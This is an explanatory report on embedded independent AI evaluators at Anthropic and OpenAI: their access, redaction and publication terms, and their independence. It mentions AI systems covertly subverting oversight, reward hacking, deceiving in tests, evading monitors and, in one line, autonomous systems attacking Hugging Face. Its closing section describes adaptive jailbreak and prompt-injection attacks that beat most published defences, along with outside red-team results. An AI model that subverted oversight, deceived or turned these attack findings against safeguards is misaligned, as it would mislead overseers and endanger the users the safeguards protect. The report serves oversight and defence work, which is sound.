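Embedded evaluators are like bank supervisors in that their daily presence lets them learn things that a visitor with a list of questions would not. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, so a bank can't make them leave, whereas embedded evaluators have only the rights that the company grants them. Embedded evaluators can publish, though, while bank supervisors generally keep their findings confidential.

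### Terms for Accenture and METR

The first partner Anthropic announced after the pledge was Accenture, a global consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

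METR's team followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators with expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. They should also be independent, with no equity in the company they evaluate and no financial or operational dependence on it. This is close to the EU Code's definition. The update also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

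Anthropic chooses the evaluators and decides whether they meet its criteria. The answers to the other questions differ between the two organisations:

| Question | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Payment and ties | Donors fund METR; Anthropic supplies free use of its models, equipment and desks | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion; Accenture also sells AI consulting |
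| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Comparable to an employee's |
| Time | Ongoing | Five-year plan to build capacity |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguards |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact | No agreed standard for reporting |

METR has fairly strong publication rights. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, so METR may be able to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them.

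Accenture would pass a test of financial dependence. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the resulting $200 million a year would be only about 0.3 percent of that revenue. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more serious tie. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help large firms adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious flaw in Claude, they could hurt a product that their colleagues install for clients.

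Accenture would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business with AI companies. It might still meet the Digital Services Act's narrower rule on related services, depending on whether its Claude consulting counts as related to testing Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations. Accenture can also hire more people than a non-profit can, which matters because so few people do this work. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

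### METR's assessment of research speed

METR's largest published work inside Anthropic examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because if a developer's models help build their successors, their capabilities could advance faster than the developer's safety work. Few outsiders could estimate the speedup, because the best evidence is in internal records and unreleased models.

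METR's work ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is roughly 137 person-days, more than twice what three evaluators would have in the 20 days that the EU's Code gives as an example. METR took no payment but used free tokens for Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

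METR's staff held about 15 interviews. They also saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on the computing power used in each area of training, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the assessment quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

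The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would explain the gap. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

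Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone with data only on public models could argue that the underlying rate of progress had hardly changed. Anthropic's internal models make that argument much harder to defend. An evaluator who tested only released models might therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

METR analysed records and interviewed staff for the assessment, which was not red-teaming and does not show how well Anthropic's safeguards would hold up against an attacker. METR's much smaller trial in March did involve attacks.

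### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

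Anthropic's reason is plausible. If a company had found a faster way to train models, publishing the details would help its competitors speed up too, which a safety assessment shouldn't do. But the same details have commercial value, and a reader can't tell which concern led to a given redaction. *Embedded Assessments* recommends a "narrowly defined" redaction right, but a right to redact any non-public information is about as broad as such a right can be.

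METR's notice makes the redactions much less misleading because it tells readers that the public case is only part of what persuaded METR. Under many confidentiality agreements, they would not know that anything was missing. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

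Trust matters more here because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached a lower number from the same documents.

### The August risk report and earlier reviews

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on automated research. Anthropic let METR read a private version, so METR could compare what the company had told the public with what it had written internally.

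In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said it was "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

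The public statement was literally true if the factor was 1.97. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe 1.3, and a reader might reasonably assume a factor well below two. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could have found this discrepancy.

The understatement was relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated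 progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't show that METR's review prompted this.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year by then. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

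In March, METR (2026) found that the evidence in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 was mostly clear. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the February report on automated research, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

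These reviews assessed the company's arguments without access to all of the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report. The autumn assessment went further because METR could analyze internal data itself and reach its own estimate.

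### Social ties, size and the power to end access

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove to be a meaningful check on it. He wrote in September, before METR's new team had started and before the November publications, so some of his predictions can now be compared with what happened.

Gyges's first point draws partly on METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict of interest.

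Gyges also questions METR's finances, since the free tokens it accepts are valuable. He reports that METR recently received $10 million through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that the money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but concedes that he can't prove it. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity would not cover such a link, because the donors own the shares.

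METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, names many of its donors and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Its income comes from several sources, including the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR therefore probably doesn't need Anthropic's goodwill to pay its staff, but it does need that goodwill to keep its access.

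The November reviews are some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. The finding that research had sped up is weak evidence, since a company might not mind if the public hears that it is improving quickly. The finding that the August report had understated the speed-up is stronger, because it reflects badly on Anthropic's candour. But social ties might affect which questions METR thinks worth asking more than what it writes, and published reports can't rule that out. Bak-Coleman noted that one member of the assessment team was also discussing a job with Anthropic.

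The objection about size still has force. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a handful evaluate models. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so six people at Anthropic would be about a quarter of them. Placing a team of six at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36 people. METR could hire with its new money, but it would compete with the AI companies for the same people.

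Finally, Gyges argues that Anthropic can end the arrangement at will and that METR knows this. Nothing in the episode so far contradicts him. A company that removed its evaluators after a critical report would attract bad publicity, which gives METR some protection while journalists are paying attention. The threat of publicity would give less protection against smaller changes, such as slower answers to data requests. *Embedded Assessments* recommends agreeing on access rights in advance and taking unresolved concerns to an oversight body, which at Anthropic would be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would help if the trust were willing to act against management.

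### Access and published evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discussed how to ensure that the companies' new promises of access produce useful results. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said of METR's team that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

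Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but could form their own view of what the evidence meant. Publication would also make it easier to spot weak evaluators and harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones.

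By that standard, the November assessment fell short in its most important part. METR had about as much access to a frontier developer's research data as any outsider has had, but readers can check only the benchmark analysis and little of the evidence METR found more persuasive. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible when companies have secrets to protect. METR's table of missing evidence is a reasonable second best, but other scientists can't re-analyse a redacted chart from a description of it.

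Officials could be given access to material that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz supports a call by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could see the full report. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would make such disclosure to officials routine for the largest developers. Anthropic could then keep its training methods from competitors, but it and its chosen evaluator would no longer be the only ones who know what the evidence contains.

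## OpenAI's embedded assessment pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just promised the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pledge also followed the news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

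The four assessors can see more than OpenAI's earlier outside testers could. But Transluce says it does not have employee-like access, and Apollo considers its own access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

### What OpenAI asked for in September

Ten days after the pledge, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains two terms the document relies on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as that its training did not reward deception. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence supports its safety cases and whether its staff follow the conditions in them.

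The document also invited outsiders to attack OpenAI's safeguards. Assessors would have grey-box access and test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from giving people extra help with hacking or biology. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and they could request redactions.

The agreements that followed in November covered only part of this plan. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts the initial focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That focus suits the incidents that led to the White House Accord, since they happened inside the companies. Customers learn less from it about whether a criminal could jailbreak the released product.

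### Three researchers lose their jobs

Between the September document and the November agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It announced the firings on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

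The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is accurate without seeing the messages and the policies, and both could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator might still share something the company had not cleared, and a company might enforce its rules more strictly when the information is embarrassing.

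Three days later, Karl Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that the firings expose the danger of self-policing, which the administration had praised when the companies signed the Accord ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, which gives him a reason to see the case as retaliation. But the firings matter for embedded evaluation whichever account is right, because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR has good reason to say less to the next evaluator.

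### Four assessors with different jobs

Under the November agreements, each organisation has a separate task. METR's task involves reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Reward hacking means earning the reward by cheating.

| Assessor | What it examines | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
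| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to find and fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and in a planned second assessment its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site, with a public report |

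Apollo's task follows the safety-case method most closely. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong testing and red-teaming do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could be false, so an outsider has something definite to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a study that stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming. This experience should save time, but it also means Apollo already has a working relationship with the company it is assessing.

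Goodfire fits the word "assessor" least well. OpenAI says the main objective of Goodfire's work is to monitor and debug training runs, and the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. If so, that is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, and its work may make OpenAI's models safer. But a company that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge the result afterwards. California's AB 1405 would bar an auditor from evaluating a control that it had materially designed or built.

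OpenAI says the programme carries out its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The Accord does not specify a level of access, and METR's planned assessment of the monitoring would be the kind of check on a company's controls that the Accord calls for. Altman's pledge set a higher standard, and Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI cited the Accord but not the pledge because it was backing away from the pledge.

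### Staff, pay and time

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. OpenAI must review and approve each participating Transluce employee, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

Some screening is reasonable for people who will sit in OpenAI's offices and read non-public documents. But a company could use the same power to keep out a critic, and security is an easy reason to give because the company can decline to explain it. When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, the provider may raise concerns about an expert but has no veto. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could object on security grounds, and a third party would decide whether the objection was sound.

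Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. This differs from OpenAI's usual practice as described a year earlier in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). *Strengthening our safety ecosystem* reported that the company offered all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, and that some declined. It also stated that payment never depended on the results. METR's general rule against accepting money from AI companies also applies to its work at OpenAI.

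When OpenAI provides free computing, it can still influence the results through how much it provides. Suppose Birch, the imaginary testing firm from earlier examples, wants to run a deception test 10,000 times because it expects the behaviour about once in 2,000 attempts. It would expect to see five cases. If the developer paid for only 1,000 runs, Birch would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing none (0.9995 to the power of 1,000), even though nobody had paid it to find less.

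OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for the pilots. A cooling-off period can protect the findings by keeping an evaluator from moving straight to a job at the company under review, or protect the company by keeping the evaluator from taking its secrets to a rival. The case of the METR team member who was discussing a job at Anthropic suggests that the first kind matters more for independence.

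The pilots are long by the standards of outside testing. Transluce's runs for six weeks from early December, which is about 28 working days excluding Christmas and New Year's Day, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code gives as an example. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, that is roughly 500 person-days, more than three times what METR spent on its study of research speed at Anthropic.

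In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time that staff and outside groups had to test its new models from several months to days. The pilots are a clear improvement, partly because their length does not depend on a launch date, but OpenAI also need not delay a launch until they finish. If it released a model in January, Apollo's reports would probably arrive too late to affect the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

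### Talking to employees

Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else at the company who approaches them, according to NPR. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to people it has not already approved.

The rule works acceptably when Apollo already has a question. If it wants to know how a monitoring system works, it can ask to speak to the engineer who built it. The rule works much worse for problems Apollo has not thought of. An employee who thinks a team has skipped a safety check can't tell Apollo privately, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI about the contact. After October, few employees would take that risk.

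Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

What Apollo learns in these conversations is also hard to publish. It needs either independent evidence or a formal confirmation from OpenAI, called an attestation. Suppose Birch is working inside Cedar, the imaginary developer, and an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for three days in May. Under Apollo's terms, Birch would have three possible outcomes:

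1. Birch finds the three-day gap in the system's logs. It can report the gap, although Cedar may still ask for redactions.
2. Birch cannot see the logs, but Cedar confirms what the engineer said. Birch can report it.
3. Birch cannot see the logs, and Cedar declines to confirm. Birch can report that Cedar declined and explain how this limits its conclusions about monitoring.

Such a rule makes sense because the engineer might be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a false claim in an evaluator's report would be unfair to Cedar. An evaluator with wide access to records can check most of what it hears, so the first outcome would be the usual one. With narrow access, much more depends on whether the company agrees to confirm the claim. The attestation rule therefore does little harm at a company that opens its records, but a lot at one that doesn't.

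### Redactions and models that never leave the company

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave outside testers very little control over publication. Contract excerpts in the 2025 post required testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. They also made the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what else they had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and named reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular that had come out after such a review.

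| Matter | Contract excerpts from 2025 | Pilots of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The report | OpenAI must approve it in writing | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions |
| The contract's terms | Confidential | Apollo and Transluce may describe the conditions they worked under |
| Unreleased models | Outputs confidential while the model is unreleased | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
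| What employees say | Confidential, like other information learned on the job | Apollo needs an attestation or independent evidence |

The new terms are better for the public in most rows, but the right to "request" redactions is stronger than it sounds. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which would cover most of what an embedded evaluator sees. Disputes are handled within OpenAI, going first to Transluce's contact there, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

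Apollo obtained a useful extra condition that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But most unfavourable findings from inside a company rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. It may redact the evidence behind a harsh conclusion, which makes the conclusion easy to dismiss.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. Suppose Birch ran the same 1,000 deception tests on three released Cedar models and on Cedar's newest model, which only its staff use, perhaps to write code and monitor other models. If the released models deceived in about 1 percent of tests and the internal one in 9 percent, Birch could publish only the 1 percent results.

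Cedar might even respond well, by deciding to keep the model internal and never release it. The public may then never learn of the result that mattered most.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect unreleased models, since test results could show competitors what it is building and how far along it is. Delaying publication would protect most of that information. The 2025 excerpts classified a model by whether it was public on the proposed publication date, so releasing it would have lifted the restriction on unreleased models. One excerpt also ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A clause that allowed publication of safety results on internal models after, for example, six months would give competitors only outdated information and still give the public a record.

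The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so managers can't keep a bad result on an internal model from the directors who oversee safety. Transluce can also take concerns to the committee directly. These arrangements are a check on management if the directors are willing to overrule managers. The unredacted version does not go to any government official, unlike the reports the FRONTIER Act would require.

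### What a report on the limits can repair

Apollo and Transluce may both tell the public about the restrictions on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo's two reports will list questions it could not assess. Transluce will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

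This right is most valuable when an evaluator finds no problems. Suppose Cedar has carried out ten training runs, one of which rewarded a model for evading its monitors, and Birch examines a single run and finds nothing wrong. Unless Birch can say that it did not examine the other nine, readers may assume the result applies to all of Cedar's training.

They also need to know who chose the run. Birch had a 10 percent chance of finding the bad run if it picked at random, but the chance could have been zero if Cedar picked. METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which is a sensible choice because a problem there would probably matter most, but it does not cover the smaller runs.

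Publishing a list of refusals may also improve evaluators' access, because OpenAI knows that readers will see what it declined. The pressure to agree is strongest for requests that journalists can understand. A refusal to let evaluators read staff messages would make headlines, while a refusal to share certain records from one stage of training probably would not, even if those records mattered more.

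Even candid evaluators can report only the gaps they know about. Without Slack or unplanned conversations, Apollo may never hear of a project it should have asked to see, so the project won't appear on its list. A notice that something is missing also doesn't show whether the missing part was harmless or alarming. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic faced the same difficulty.

Readers may also never reach the section on limits. OpenAI can truthfully announce that four outside organisations are assessing its safety work, and far more people will see the announcement than read an appendix on access. The right works best when someone with power over the company reads the whole report, such as a regulator who could require access after seeing a long list of refusals.

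### The dispute over access

Transluce addressed Altman's pledge, stating that its own access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. It will still be able to see internal information that external evaluators have not generally had, including the raw reasoning text of some models, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

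In late September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". In November it accepted what it called "scoped rules of access", and it has said that the terms do not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke is right, Apollo's four claims are in doubt, because assessors can't use part of one training run to check a claim that models have not attempted subversion during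 internal use.

Some critics would have preferred that Apollo refuse to sign, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Refusing would have denied OpenAI credit for a programme that falls short of the company's pledge. But it would also have left the work to less demanding evaluators, or to nobody, and Apollo could not have described the restrictions from experience. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but he insists that they do not fulfil the pledge.

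OpenAI defends the limits mainly by saying that the pilots are a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen for their importance to the main safety claims. Security and intellectual property also appear to be reasons for the limits, since under the terms assessors work on site, OpenAI vets them, and it can ask them to remove proprietary material.

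The security concern is serious, since METR's access key was stolen and every additional person who can read training code is another target. On-site devices and background checks address that risk directly. The approved list of employees does much less to reduce it, because talking to one more engineer would not make a vetted evaluator a greater theft risk. The list makes more sense as a way to protect intellectual property, but the redaction right already keeps trade secrets out of the reports.

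Anthropic's arrangement with METR also weakens OpenAI's case for limiting access, because Anthropic has the same reasons to fear theft and competitors and still granted much wider access. Anthropic may be taking too much risk, or METR may have had a head start from a year of reviewing Anthropic's reports, though METR and Apollo had both worked with OpenAI before too. The two companies differ less on publication, since Anthropic also kept a broad right to redact and used it heavily.

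A small pilot is a fair start if the next phase is larger. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not settled the details. Transluce's list of declined requests should be public by then, or soon after, and anyone will be able to compare it with the new terms.

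## Whether these testers can match an adaptive attacker

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study how the companies train and supervise their models. Customers and regulators also want to know whether a released model would withstand someone determined to misuse it. Testers can find that out only if they come close to matching an adaptive attacker.

### Four conditions for an adaptive test

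A test that simulated such an attacker would meet four conditions:

1. The testers know how the defence works.
2. They can change the attack after every failure.
3. They have about as much time, skill and computing power as the attackers the developer is worried about.
4. They attack again after every fix.

The first condition matches a long-standing assumption among computer security experts that the enemy knows the system. Criminals don't get a developer's documentation, but design details leak, and attackers can work many of them out from how a system responds. A defence that works only while its design is secret could fail once someone publishes it.

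The fourth condition matters because a fix usually blocks only the version of an attack that the testers reported, and the developer may wrongly believe it has solved the problem.

### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

Developers often test safeguards by running a fixed list of known attacks against each model. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that scores very well on them can still be easy to break.

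In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page or document for a model to read and obey. Most of the defences' creators had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

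Two of the defences, for example, added wording to the model's instructions. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95 percent. Against a defence that trained the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Three of four separate filters, including a commercial product from Google, failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time.

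Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why the fixed sets of attacks were misleading. First, the sets are small, and developers often design or train a defence on similar attacks, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises what it has seen. Second, real attackers invent new attacks. A system that handles 95 percent of new cases is useful in most machine learning applications, but an attacker will look for the other 5 percent and use them every time.

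The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. This result is a good reason to include people in any serious test, although a hired team of three may not do as well as 500 competitors.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with a large budget, so their results don't show how hard the defences were to break. Most of the defences were research proposals rather than the full set of protections around a commercial model, though they found that combining several filters failed to stop their attacks. They concede that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

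Later tests of commercial models show a smaller gap. Franco (2026), who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports that the models blocked almost all of the fixed attacks, and that most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than a tenth of the requests. The exact rates are uncertain because a panel of three AI models decided which attacks had succeeded, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such automated judges can be unreliable.

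Developers have started to report both kinds of test. For its fixed set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used attacks that other AI models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models were bound to do worse on these attacks. To check that Astra had not only learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

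The adaptive test gives the attacker a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This is a much harder standard than an average refusal rate, because even a small chance of failure on each attempt adds up. However, OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the model in public use, so the tests measure only one layer of the defence.

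### What outside testers have found

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the head of UK AISI's red team said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had put much more work into the biological safeguards. If a developer announced only the five-hour result, customers might wrongly assume that the model was that hard to jailbreak for every kind of harm.

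The safeguards are improving. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. But the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. AISI says its 2025 biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic also found new routes to universal jailbreaks.

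In 2026, the institute's red team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking advice from it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

American government testers examined the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after a public dispute. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the export controls of 12 June to the government learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's hacking safeguards. Anthropic had already put the model through "extensive internal and external red-teaming", in SecurityWeek's words.

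Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration in the Amazon report. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

CAISI then tested both the old and new safeguards, a rare public example of an outside body retesting a fix. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but does not disclose how long they tested or what access they had. CAISI had been told that month to pause its public reports, so the only public account of its findings comes from Anthropic.

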